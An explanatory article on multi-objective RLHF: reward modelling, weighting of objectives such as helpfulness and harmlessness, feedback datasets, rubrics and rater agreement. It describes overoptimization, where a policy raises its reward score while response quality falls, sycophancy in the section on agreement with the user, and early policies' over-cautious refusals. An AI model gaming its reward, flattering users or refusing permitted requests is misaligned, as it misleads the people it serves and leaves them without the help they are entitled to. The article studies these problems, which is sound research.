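# How multi-objective RLHF is evaluated, and whether its gains reach real users

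## What multi-objective RLHF is, and what a claimed gain has to show

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers usually turn those judgements into a single score for overall quality and train the model to write responses that score well. In multi-objective RLHF, they keep a separate score for each of several qualities, called objectives, such as a chat assistant's helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and train the model for several of them at once.

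Developers separate the objectives because they conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response gives a full, well-organized answer, and another refuses and mentions the legal risks. The first is more helpful and the second is less harmful, so a labeler who can only mark one as "better" has to decide which quality matters more. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, their paper on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. They prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, but asked labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. People also disagree about the right balance, and Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) object in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*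 that the single reward model in ordinary RLHF represents only the average labeler.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Multi-objective methods still build on the steps the InstructGPT team used. About 40 contractors wrote example responses, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those examples. Labelers then ranked four to nine of the model's responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model with its final layer removed so that it takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number.

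The link between a number and a choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write *r*(*x*, *y*) for the score of response *y* to prompt *x*. The probability that a labeler prefers response A to response B is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

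Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters so that the formula assigns a high probability to the labelers' choices. This is done by minimizing the average of −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>w</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>l</sub>)) over all pairs of a preferred response *y*<sub>w</sub> and a rejected response *y*<sub>l</sub>. Because the formula uses only the gap between scores, adding ten to every score would change nothing. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Ouyang and colleagues set it at the average score of the labelers' own example responses.

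In the last step the fine-tuned model becomes the policy, the standard name in reinforcement learning for a rule that produces actions, here responses to prompts. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the policy's parameters towards responses that score higher. The quantity it maximizes is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right],$$

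where π is the policy, π<sub>ref</sub> is the model it started from, and the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The subtracted term, averaged in this way, is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. A larger β makes movement more expensive. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates people's judgement, and a policy that trains too hard against it can raise its score while the quality of its responses falls, a failure known as overoptimization.

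### Several rewards and a weighted sum

With several objectives there are several reward models, and each response receives a list of scores, the reward vector (*r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>N</sub>). PPO needs a single number to maximize. The usual remedy is linear scalarization: choose preference weights *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>N</sub>, none negative and together summing to one, and put the weighted sum

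$$r_{\mathbf{w}}(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_N r_N(x,y)$$

in the place of *r* in the training formula. Everything else stays as it was.

The example below shows what the weights do. It uses the prompt "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?", which *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) uses to illustrate its own method. The table gives invented scores from two reward models for three possible replies. The last three columns hold the weighted sums, with the weight on helpfulness first.

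| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of game animals | 2.0 | −0.5 | **1.50** | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| List, with advice to check laws and licences | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.36 | **1.15** | 0.94 |
| Refusal | −1.0 | 1.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 | **1.00** |

A different reply scores highest under each weighting. The model that Lee and colleagues trained behaved much like this. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed animals; at an even split, it added a reminder about local laws and licences; and with all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer. No reply in the table beats another on both objectives. Achievable trade-offs like these, where a gain on one objective means a loss on another, form a Pareto front.

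The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the scores it multiplies. If every harmlessness score in the table were multiplied by ten, the winner in the 0.8 / 0.2 column would change from the plain list to the list with legal advice, even though nobody's preferences had changed. Such differences in scale can arise without any mistake. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap in score is the log odds of a labeler's choice, so an objective on which labelers nearly always agree produces wide gaps and has more influence at the same weight. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore rescales each reward to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one before using it.

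### How the methods differ

The most direct method is to pick a grid of weightings, such as 0.0/1.0, 0.1/0.9 and so on, and train a separate policy with reinforcement learning for each. Zhou and colleagues replace the reinforcement learning with a simpler loss computed directly on labelled pairs. Training took about a third as much compute in their experiments, but they still need a separate model for every weighting. Total training time therefore grows with the number of weightings. In Lee and colleagues' comparison on two objectives, training for eleven weightings took about 102 hours on a single GPU, while their own method took about 9.

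Merging cuts the number of training runs to one per objective. In *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023), each model starts from the same parameters and trains on its own reward. The finished parameters are then averaged in proportions set by the user's weighting of the objectives. The method relies on the empirical finding that, on every reward, the averaged model scores at least as high as the average of the separate models' scores. Averaging does not work this way for models with different architectures or starting parameters.

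Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, leave the separately trained models intact and combine their predictions during generation. At each step, every model assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token (a word or part of a word). The method raises each probability to the power of that model's weight, multiplies the results for each candidate, and picks the token with the highest product. The models may differ in size but must share a vocabulary, and all must run at every step.

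Other methods train a single model and write the user's wishes into its prompt. Yang and colleagues add the scores each response received to its training prompt, then fine-tune the model to produce responses that fit those scores. When the model is used, the prompt contains target scores, which a conversion rule derives from the preference weights. With two objectives weighted 0.8 and 0.2, the simplest version of the rule sets the target for the favoured objective at its maximum and the other two fifths of the way up its range. He, Yang and colleagues (2026, *One Model for All*) and Lee and colleagues write the weights themselves into the prompt ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful") and use reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on them.

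Developers can also replace a weight with a constraint. Dai and colleagues train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then maximize expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit. Developers choose the limit, and training adjusts the trade-off between the two objectives by raising a multiplier on the cost when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. A limit needs a meaningful zero, which comparisons between responses don't provide, so labelers also marked each response as safe or unsafe, and the cost model is trained to put the boundary between the two at zero. The limit applies to the average cost, so individual responses can still exceed it. A more recent variant, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), leaves the model's parameters frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost during generation.

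### One blend or a range

For evaluation, it matters more who chooses the balance between objectives, and when. Some methods deliver one finished model with the balance built in. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Meta's researchers trained a chatbot policy on three reward models at once. One was fitted to the "Love" reactions that Meta AI users can leave on a message, one to expert annotators' judgements of helpfulness, and one to safety. Constrained training, as in *Safe RLHF*, also produces a single model. Merging, prediction mixing and prompt conditioning offer a range of trade-offs and leave the choice open until the model is in use. He et al. reserve the word "alignment" for optimizing towards a fixed preference, and call a model's systematic response to a stated preference "controllability".

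*Preference Orchestrator* (2025) falls somewhere between, since it predicts suitable weights from each prompt rather than letting the user set them. To the user, it is one product with one behaviour, and evaluators can test it that way.

To test a fixed blend of objectives, evaluators compare one model with another. If the new model is better on every objective, the comparison needs no weights. If it gains 0.5 on helpfulness and loses 0.3 on harmlessness, it is ahead by 0.1 at equal weights but behind by 0.06 when helpfulness is weighted 0.3 and harmlessness 0.7, so someone has to choose the weights. The important question is then whether the people who use the product are better off with that balance.

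A claimed gain needs more evidence when a method offers a range of trade-offs. The whole set should improve on the rival's set. Papers often compare the two by hypervolume, the size of the region between a front and a chosen reference point. Users should also receive the balance they request, because a wide range is of little use if a request for 80% harmlessness produces some other mixture. A method can pass the first test without giving users any choice of balance. A company may adopt it for its excellent front and then ship it at one setting, so its users experience only one point on that front.

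### The argument from a score to a benefit

Published gains are mostly measured with reward-model scores. Shi and colleagues report 12.8% more overall reward than parameter merging when three objectives are weighted equally, and Lee and colleagues report the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives they tested. Shi and colleagues caution that higher rewards don't fully justify a new method, because of overoptimization, and they print sample responses alongside the scores.

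Rame and colleagues formally distinguish the proxy rewards *R*<sub>1</sub>, …, *R*<sub>N</sub>, which training maximizes, from the user's actual reward. The actual reward is what matters, but developers usually cannot specify it in advance. The paper proves that if the user's reward is a weighted sum of the proxies, and if the merged models cover the Pareto front, then some merged model is the best available for that user. The result depends on whether the proxies, suitably weighted, add up to what the user wants. Inferring a benefit to users from a better score requires many assumptions about the labels, the reward models, the tests and the users, which can be stated as six premises.

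1. **The labels measure the objective.** When labelers mark one response as more harmless than another, their marks track harmlessness and not some other feature of the text, such as its length or its politeness.
2. **The reward model reproduces the labels.** Given a new pair of responses like those the labelers saw, it gives the higher score to the one they would have chosen.
3. **It still does so on text the trained policy writes.** Training moves the policy towards responses that score highly, and so away from the responses that labelers compared. The premise is that a higher score goes on meaning a better response there.
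4. **The summary score ranks sets of trade-offs as users would.** If one method has the larger hypervolume, users choosing from its range would do better than users choosing from the rival's. For a fixed blend the corresponding premise is that its weights, or its limit on harm, match the balance users want.
5. **Test prompts and judges stand in for real users.** The prompts resemble what people ask of the product, and the labelers or language models that judge the responses prefer what its users would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues had to rely on this premise, since their labelers had not written the prompts and had to infer what the customer meant.
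6. **What users approve of is what serves them.** A response that earns a Love reaction, a vote or a return visit also leaves the user better informed, or further along with the task.

The argument needs all six. If one fails, the measured gain no longer supports the claim about users, though the claim may still be true for other reasons. For example, a model can improve people's work even when its training labels were poor. Developers with a live product can also test the claim more directly by randomly assigning users to the old or new model and comparing their behaviour. This evidence doesn't depend on reward models, fronts or stand-in judges. But if the trial records only reactions or continued use, its result still depends on the premise that approval tracks benefit. The approval signal in Meta's system was also sparse, with about one message in a thousand receiving a Love reaction.

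## How feedback is collected for each objective

Researchers collect feedback on each objective in multi-objective training by asking raters a question, and its wording affects what the labels measure. Two teams can both collect "helpfulness" labels and mean different things by the word. In 2023, researchers at Peking University told raters to ignore correctness when judging helpfulness, but in a successor project a year later they told raters to put correctness first. Designs also differ in which prompts raters see, whether raters compare responses or score them one at a time, and how much of each judgement the researchers keep.

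### Separate conversations for separate objectives

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built one of the first datasets with a separate label for each objective, now called HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless"). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the data was collected. Workers from two online job platforms, MTurk and Upwork, chatted with an AI assistant. At each turn, the worker typed a message, saw two replies and chose one, using a scale that also showed how strong the preference was. The conversation continued from the chosen reply. The team discarded choices at the weakest strength and treated all the others as plain wins and losses.

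In the helpfulness task, workers asked for advice or for help with writing or another text-based job, and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they did red teaming, which means attacking a system to expose its faults. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a companion study, gives the instruction to get the assistant "to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". In this task, workers chose the more harmful reply, so a reward model for harmlessness has to be trained with their choices reversed.

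Bai and colleagues mostly left workers to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but gave them some guidance on helpfulness. They told workers that the assistant should help as a friend or subject expert would, and should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. They also told workers never to reward invented facts or web addresses. Their helpfulness label therefore also measures some honesty and a little harmlessness.

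About 30 regular workers received the high-priority tasks. A second group, drawn from MTurk, worked less regularly and mostly did red teaming, so the two objectives depended partly on different people. The comparisons came in three rounds, as the models behind the assistant improved.

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A model without RLHF training | 44,000 | 42,000 |
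| The same model, with an early reward model picking the best of (usually) 16 candidates | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about once a week | 22,000 | none |

Almost all the harmlessness data thus concerns replies from the weakest model.

The design lets workers hold ordinary conversations on subjects they choose and gives each objective prompts on which it matters, without requiring anyone to weigh helpfulness against harm. But no pair of replies carries both labels, so the data cannot show how often the more helpful reply is also the more harmful one. The harmlessness labels also come only from hostile conversations, so a reward model cannot learn from them that refusing a harmless question is a fault. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance on the other. On a hostile prompt, a helpfulness model will often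 give the higher score to the reply that the red-teamer marked as harmful.

Asking for the worse reply also made red-team conversations deteriorate, because each conversation continued from the reply the worker chose. After the first turn, the data therefore held few examples of a good response to a harmful request. A reply such as "I can't answer that" was probably enough to earn a very good score. Bai and colleagues wanted something more like a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it. They blame the design for some of their early policies' over-cautious replies, and they advise other teams to have workers choose the better reply. However, in early versions of the task, some workers found it confusing to provoke harm and pick the least harmful reply at the same time.

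### Two judgments on the same pair

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from a Peking University group, put both labels on the same responses. Its prompts were the opening questions from Anthropic's red-team conversations and others from a Chinese safety dataset. Alpaca-7B, a small language model, wrote several answers to each prompt. More than 70 raters, all with at least a college education, then rated the answers in two stages.

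In the first stage, a rater checks one question and its answer against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, financial crime and animal abuse. The pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category. Raters judge the question and answer together, so an answer that defuses a hostile question makes the pair safe. In the second stage, a rater sees one question with several answers and their safety labels from the first stage, and ranks the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer must rank above every unsafe one. Raters also record their confidence on a scale from 0 to 3 and can flag a safety label that looks wrong.

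The team first tried to collect all the feedback in a single pass. Researchers and raters disagreed so often about what counted as a harmless answer to a harmful question that much of the ranking data was unusable, and after two weeks the team split the task.

The written instructions separate the objectives more sharply than Anthropic's did. For helpfulness, the instructions tell raters to ignore safety, law, morality and even correctness, since "what is important is to get the job done". If a user asks for a plan for a crime, the more detailed and workable plan ranks higher. For harmlessness, a flat refusal counts as safe but ranks below an answer that adds advice, facts or legal grounds. This ranking gives a reward model some of the information that the red-team data lacked for telling a good refusal from a curt one.

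The larger of two releases has 16,851 prompts and 99,734 distinct question–answer pairs. Each pair received 3.34 safety labels on average, and raters made 361,903 comparisons for each objective. Researchers can count how often the two rankings disagree, and the safe and unsafe labels provide the zero point that the cost model in *Safe RLHF* needs. However, nearly all the prompts came from attempts to provoke a model, so a helpfulness reward model trained on this data learns mostly from requests such as how to steal from a shop, and little from the letters, recipes and code that make up ordinary use.

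The successor dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), expands the list of harms to 19 categories and has raters assign each unsafe answer one of three levels of severity. A person can deal with minor harm alone, moderate harm calls for a government or professional agency, and severe harm calls for national or international resources. The 28 full-time raters labelled 265,000 question–answer pairs from 44,600 prompts and compared 166,800 pairs of responses. Language models wrote more than three quarters of the prompts.

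This project also redefined helpfulness. Raters now compared responses first on accuracy, then on how much relevant information they gave, then on how well they followed the instructions. Reward models trained on these labels and on BeaverTails would both be called "helpfulness" models, but a fluent, wrong answer could do well under the older BeaverTails rating instructions and badly under the newer ones.

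Raters also gave each pair a third judgment, a single overall preference that weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. This let the team test whether separate labels for each objective work better than a single one. On their Llama 3 model, training on the single preference produced a policy that beat its starting point in 86.8% of comparisons on harmlessness and 82.5% on helpfulness. With separate labels, the figures were 92.5% and 87.8%. Some of the gap may come from the training method rather than the labels, because the team used ordinary RLHF for the single preference and the constrained method of *Safe RLHF* for the separate labels.

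### Scores on several attributes

A comparison records only which response won, so a pair of excellent responses and a pair of terrible ones look the same in the data. Raters can avoid this by scoring each response on its own. *HelpSteer* (2023), from NVIDIA, describes a dataset of about 37,000 responses, each scored from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. About 200 raters in the United States, hired through the labelling company Scale AI, gave the scores. Their guidelines defined every attribute and every level of the scale, with examples.

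Scores of this kind let researchers compare responses to different prompts, and a reward model can learn to predict them directly, without the Bradley–Terry formula. Researchers can also decide later which attributes to train on and how much weight to give each. For two of the five attributes, they must first decide whether a higher score is better. A verbosity score of 4, for example, describes a long response, which only some users want, so verbosity may need a negative weight.

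A dataset that scores five attributes may not provide five separate objectives. In the follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), the correlation between correctness and helpfulness is 0.943, up from 0.853 in the first dataset. (A correlation of 1 would mean that one score could be computed exactly from the other.) Shifting weight between these two attributes would probably change few rankings. Coherence averages 3.63 out of 4, which leaves a policy little room to improve. Only complexity and verbosity vary largely independently of helpfulness, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.06. None of the five attributes covers harm, so a developer who wants a harmlessness objective must find labels elsewhere.

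### One request under three designs

The table compares three feedback designs using an example published with PKU-SafeRLHF. A user whose company faces a government lawsuit asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. Reply A suggests paying through an intermediary and disguising where the money came from. Reply B warns that bribery is illegal and recommends a lawyer. The middle row gives the real record. The other two show what the same pair of replies would plausibly have produced under the other designs, and the scores in the last row are invented.

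| Design | What the rater does | What the dataset holds |
|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations, as in Bai and colleagues | Types the request as a red-teamer, sees A and B, picks the more harmful | A is more harmful than B. No helpfulness label. The next turn continues from A. |
| Two judgments on one pair, as in Ji, Hong and colleagues | Labels the safety of each reply, then compares them on each objective | A: unsafe; privacy violation, economic crime and white-collar crime; moderate harm. B: safe. B is more helpful. B is more harmless. |
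| Attribute scores, as in *HelpSteer* | Scores each reply from 0 to 4 on five attributes | A: helpfulness 3, correctness 2, coherence 4, complexity 2, verbosity 2. B: 2, 3, 4, 1, 1. No harmlessness score. |

The first record trains a harmlessness reward model to score B higher, but it gives a helpfulness model nothing to learn from. The third trains a helpfulness model to score the advice on bribery higher, unless the rater marked it down out of disapproval.

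In the real record, the rater judged B more helpful, although A should have won under the BeaverTails instructions because it at least tries to do what the user asked. The rater may have thought A's plan wouldn't work, or the judgement about safety may have influenced the one about helpfulness; no reason is recorded. In the other example that Ji, Hong and colleagues print, a request for ways to break into a government database, the two labels do favour different replies. Both replies are unsafe, and the more detailed one is rated more helpful but less harmless.

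### Marking errors in the text

All the labels so far apply to a whole response. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had workers mark the exact words that were wrong and name the type of error. The model's task was to answer factual questions from supplied passages. The team fine-tuned a model on 1,000 example answers, then had it write one answer to each remaining question in a training and development set of about 4,350 questions.

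Workers checked each answer for three kinds of error. They first marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. In the remaining text, they marked claims that the passages contradicted or didn't support. They then checked whether the answer as a whole was missing information and identified the sentences in the passages that contained it. Finally, they rewrote the answer to fix all the errors. Each mark recorded the error type and where the marked text began and ended. Two workers marking the same answer seldom chose the same boundaries, so the team used coarser units for training: part of a sentence for irrelevance, a sentence for factual errors, and the full answer for missing information.

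The same group of workers also compared answers in the usual way, judging all six pairs from a set of four. Marking up one answer and comparing four each took about six minutes per question and paid $1.65, so the more detailed feedback covered fewer answers in the same time.

Detailed marks allow more precise rewards. Wu and colleagues trained one reward model per error type. The models for irrelevance and factual errors score the text piece by piece, while the model for missing information gives the finished answer one score. In their example, the policy is asked whether water boils quicker at high altitude. It answers first that water takes longer to boil, which is false, and then that water boils at a lower temperature there, which is true. The factuality model gives the first sentence −0.5 and the second +0.5. A reward model for overall quality gives the entire answer −0.35, which doesn't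 show which sentence to change.

Error marking suits objectives that people can define by what goes wrong, but it has no obvious use for humour or warmth. Workers also need reference passages to judge the facts. Because they check relevance before truth, nobody tests irrelevant claims for truth, and the factuality model gets no labels on that text.

For some objectives, developers collect no new feedback. In a second experiment, on toxic language, Wu and colleagues used Perspective, an existing toxicity detector that Google's Jigsaw unit trained on millions of examples from online platforms that people had labelled. This saves the cost of labelling, but none of those examples came from the model that Wu and colleagues wanted to train.

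### Language models as raters, and rubrics

Human labels are slow to collect, so some researchers have language models do the rating instead. The best-known multi-attribute example is UltraFeedback, released in 2023. It contains four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, and GPT-4 scored every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The format resembles NVIDIA's, but one model supplied all the scores, so any consistent bias it has toward a certain tone or layout affects the entire dataset.

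Some datasets combine human and AI feedback. For PKU-SafeRLHF, human raters chose the labels after seeing GPT-4's suggested labels and analysis for each response. GPT-4 then checked a fifth of the finished labels, and a batch went back for relabelling if fewer than 80% passed. Human inspectors and researchers checked further samples.

By 2025 and 2026 many developers had moved on to rubrics. A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good response, and a language model scores responses against each criterion. BeaverTails raters had already worked from a list of 14 harms, but that list was the same for every prompt, while a rubric can include requirements specific to one prompt. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up, in which the policy writes eight responses to each prompt. The judge model scores each response seven times, each time with a different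 one of the other responses beside it for reference, so one prompt takes 56 rounds of scoring. In each round, the judge scores the response on every criterion, usually out of 10.

For each pairing, linear scalarization then combines each response's scores on the criteria into a total. The response with the higher total gains 2 points for a clear win or 1 for a narrow win, and the other loses the same number. A response's reward is the sum of its points over all seven pairings.

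Fixed weights can favour polish over substance. Suppose a user wants a letter to a landlord that mentions the end date of the lease, and the rubric has three equally weighted criteria: fluency, politeness and the date. Response A scores 9, 9 and 2, and response B scores 6, 6 and 7. A wins 20 to 19, although it leaves out the date the user asked for. Huang and colleagues point out that policies learn easy criteria such as fluency early in training, and that fixed weights keep rewarding them.

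To fix this, they shrink the weight of any criterion that the better responses already satisfy. If those responses average 9 out of 10 on a criterion, its weight is multiplied by roughly (1 − 0.9)<sup>2</sup> = 0.01. At an average of 4 out of 10, the factor is (1 − 0.4)<sup>2</sup> = 0.36. With factors of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.36, B beats A in the letter example by 2.64 to 0.90. (The method then rescales the weights to keep their total constant, which doesn't affect which one wins.) Across three models, this raised average benchmark scores by between 1.4 and 2.5 points over the best fixed weighting. But the weights now depend on how much the policy has left to learn, so they no longer serve the purpose of preference weights, which is to express how much a user cares about each quality.

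Unlike all the earlier designs, rubrics provide feedback during the final training run. An automated judge uses the rubric to score the policy's own responses as training goes on. Anthropic's workers and the Peking University raters judged responses before that run, and a reward model had to extend their judgements to whatever the policy wrote later. With a rubric, no person looks at the responses being scored, and a quality missing from the rubric is rewarded only by accident. A language model may also set the weights, as in one version of the experiments by Huang and colleagues, where GPT-4o decided how much each criterion should count.

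## Whether the labels measure the objective they name

Raters can agree with one another and still be wrong. Measurement researchers therefore distinguish reliability (how consistently raters give the same answer) from validity (how well that answer measures the intended quality). The claim that a better score benefits users depends on validity, but most published figures on labels measure reliability.

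Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, show how far a label can differ from the objective it names. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that made the tone cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each response contained a factual error. The researchers then checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of responses with a factual error, excluding refusals.

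| Tone of the response | Errors according to crowdworkers | Errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones in the opposite order from the researchers. Yet in a previous round of the study, crowdworkers' agreement on factual errors was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters also agree when they both overlook an error, so this score doesn't show that their labels were accurate. The researchers' own labels cover only a few hundred responses and may contain mistakes too, but those mistakes would not easily explain a tenfold gap on authoritative text. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels would learn to treat a confident tone as a sign of accuracy.

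### How often raters agree

Some projects report the share of pairs on which two raters agree. Others report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

The table below gives figures for single objectives from four projects. Dai and colleagues compared their separate labels with a single combined preference. The *HelpSteer2* figures come from its first round of labelling and use weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when ratings are close. *Athena* (2024) had three people judge the actions of an AI agent, and *SHARD* (2026), which presents a safety training method, had three people compare 50 pairs of responses.

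| Source | Objective | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Helpfulness | 69.0% of pairs |
| | Safety | 66.5% of pairs |
| | One combined preference | 61.7% of pairs |
| *HelpSteer2* | Helpfulness | κ = 0.47 |
| | Correctness | κ = 0.47 |
| | Verbosity | κ = 0.34 |
| | Coherence | κ = 0.17 |
| *Athena* | Safety | κ = 0.76 |
| | Helpfulness | κ = 0.44 |
| *SHARD* | Helpfulness | κ = 0.48 |

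If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, 69% corresponds to a kappa of 0.38. Dai and colleagues found more agreement with separate questions than with the combined one, which supports splitting the objectives. But agreement on helpfulness is below 0.5 in every row, and *Athena* attributes its low figure to raters having no shared definition of the word. The figure for coherence is very low, probably because nearly all the responses in that dataset were coherent, so raters had few real differences to agree about.

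### The limit that disagreement sets

Disagreement among raters also limits how well a reward model can do when researchers test it against their labels. Suppose that every pair contains one better response, and that two raters each pick it with probability *p*, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement *a* is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

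If they agree on 63% of pairs, the square root is about 0.51 and *p* is about 0.755. A reward model that always chose the better response would still match a single rater's label only 75.5% of the time, because the rater is wrong on the rest. For the figures from Dai and colleagues, the same formula gives limits of about 81% for helpfulness, 79% for safety and 74% for the combined preference.

The equation has a second solution, *p* = 0.245. Raters who picked the worse response about three times out of four would agree with each other as often as raters who picked the better response at that rate, so agreement alone cannot show that the labels favor the better response.

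The calculation assumes that raters are equally skilled, never declare a tie and find every pair equally hard. Real pairs vary in difficulty, which lowers the limit. In the extreme case, raters all get 26% of pairs right and guess at random on the rest. Two raters then agree on 26% of pairs plus half of the remaining 74%, which is again 63%, and a perfect reward model also matches 63% of labels. Other mixtures fall between these cases, so 75.5% is the most a perfect model could reach.

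The least realistic assumption is that the raters make errors independently. If both tend to trust a confident tone, they make the same mistakes, and the formula overstates their accuracy. A reward model with the same bias can then match the labels better than a perfect one.

### Disagreement that is not error

The same figures can arise without any rater error. Suppose that on every pair 75.5% of people sincerely prefer one response and the rest prefer the other. Two people drawn at random then agree 63% of the time, and a reward model that sides with the majority matches 75.5% of labels. If disagreement comes from independent errors, a majority vote of three raters is right about 85% of the time, and adding raters improves it further. If it comes from differing values, adding raters only gives a more precise estimate of the minority's size. A reward model would then need information about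 whose preference it is predicting to match more than 75.5% of labels.

Preference weights can handle disagreement about how much each quality matters. They cannot help if two people mean different things by "helpful".

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces much annotator disagreement to causes other than carelessness, including ambiguous prompts and differences of taste over layout or technical depth. Safety labels have hard cases too, such as a BeaverTails exchange in which the user asks how much it costs to pay off the referee of a girls' school soccer match. The dataset labels the exchange safe, but the language models used as raters in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) split almost evenly on it.

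Asking the same person again can help separate the two explanations. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people usually repeat a real preference when asked later or in different words, but often don't repeat an answer they gave only to complete the task. Removing the least consistent raters from two datasets of human ratings flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random noise would mostly have averaged out, so the inconsistent raters must have leaned in a particular direction. The remaining raters aren't necessarily right, though, because the two groups may also have differed in their values.

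Consistency checks don't detect when raters consistently apply different definitions of the same label. One rater may always read "helpful" as "informative" while another always reads it as "emotionally supportive". Both would pass, but a dataset that pools their labels measures neither quality cleanly.

### When one quality affects the label for another

Raters find it hard to judge one quality without being influenced by others. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant but should have been no less factual than usual. Crowdworkers rated them worse not only on relevance but also on factual accuracy and self-contradiction. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first and let it influence each separate judgement.

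The same study found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and ratings of overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered those ratings the most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

Evidence on whether raters prefer longer responses is mixed. Hosking and colleagues found that they did, until the responses became repetitive. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) lists "is longer and more detailed" among the ten strongest predictors of preference in a dataset of Reddit votes. But in the data used in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. A preference for length isn't always a bias, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs.

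Shared biases cause a particular problem when developers train on several objectives. Suppose that confident tone *t* adds 0.3*t* to a response's helpfulness score and 0.5*t* to its accuracy score. With weight *w* on helpfulness, the weighted sum contains a bonus for tone of

$$0.3w\,t + 0.5(1-w)\,t = (0.5 - 0.2w)\,t.$$

The bonus for sounding sure is between 0.3*t* and 0.5*t* at every weighting of helpfulness and accuracy, so a user who shifts the balance between them can change the size of the bonus but can't remove it.

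### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek approval by telling users what they want to hear, is the most studied of these biases. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs, then fitted a model to predict the raters' choices from those features.

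The feature-based model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. A single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by up to about 6%, and matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest features. The labels also rewarded truthfulness, which conflicts with matching the user's views only when the user is mistaken.

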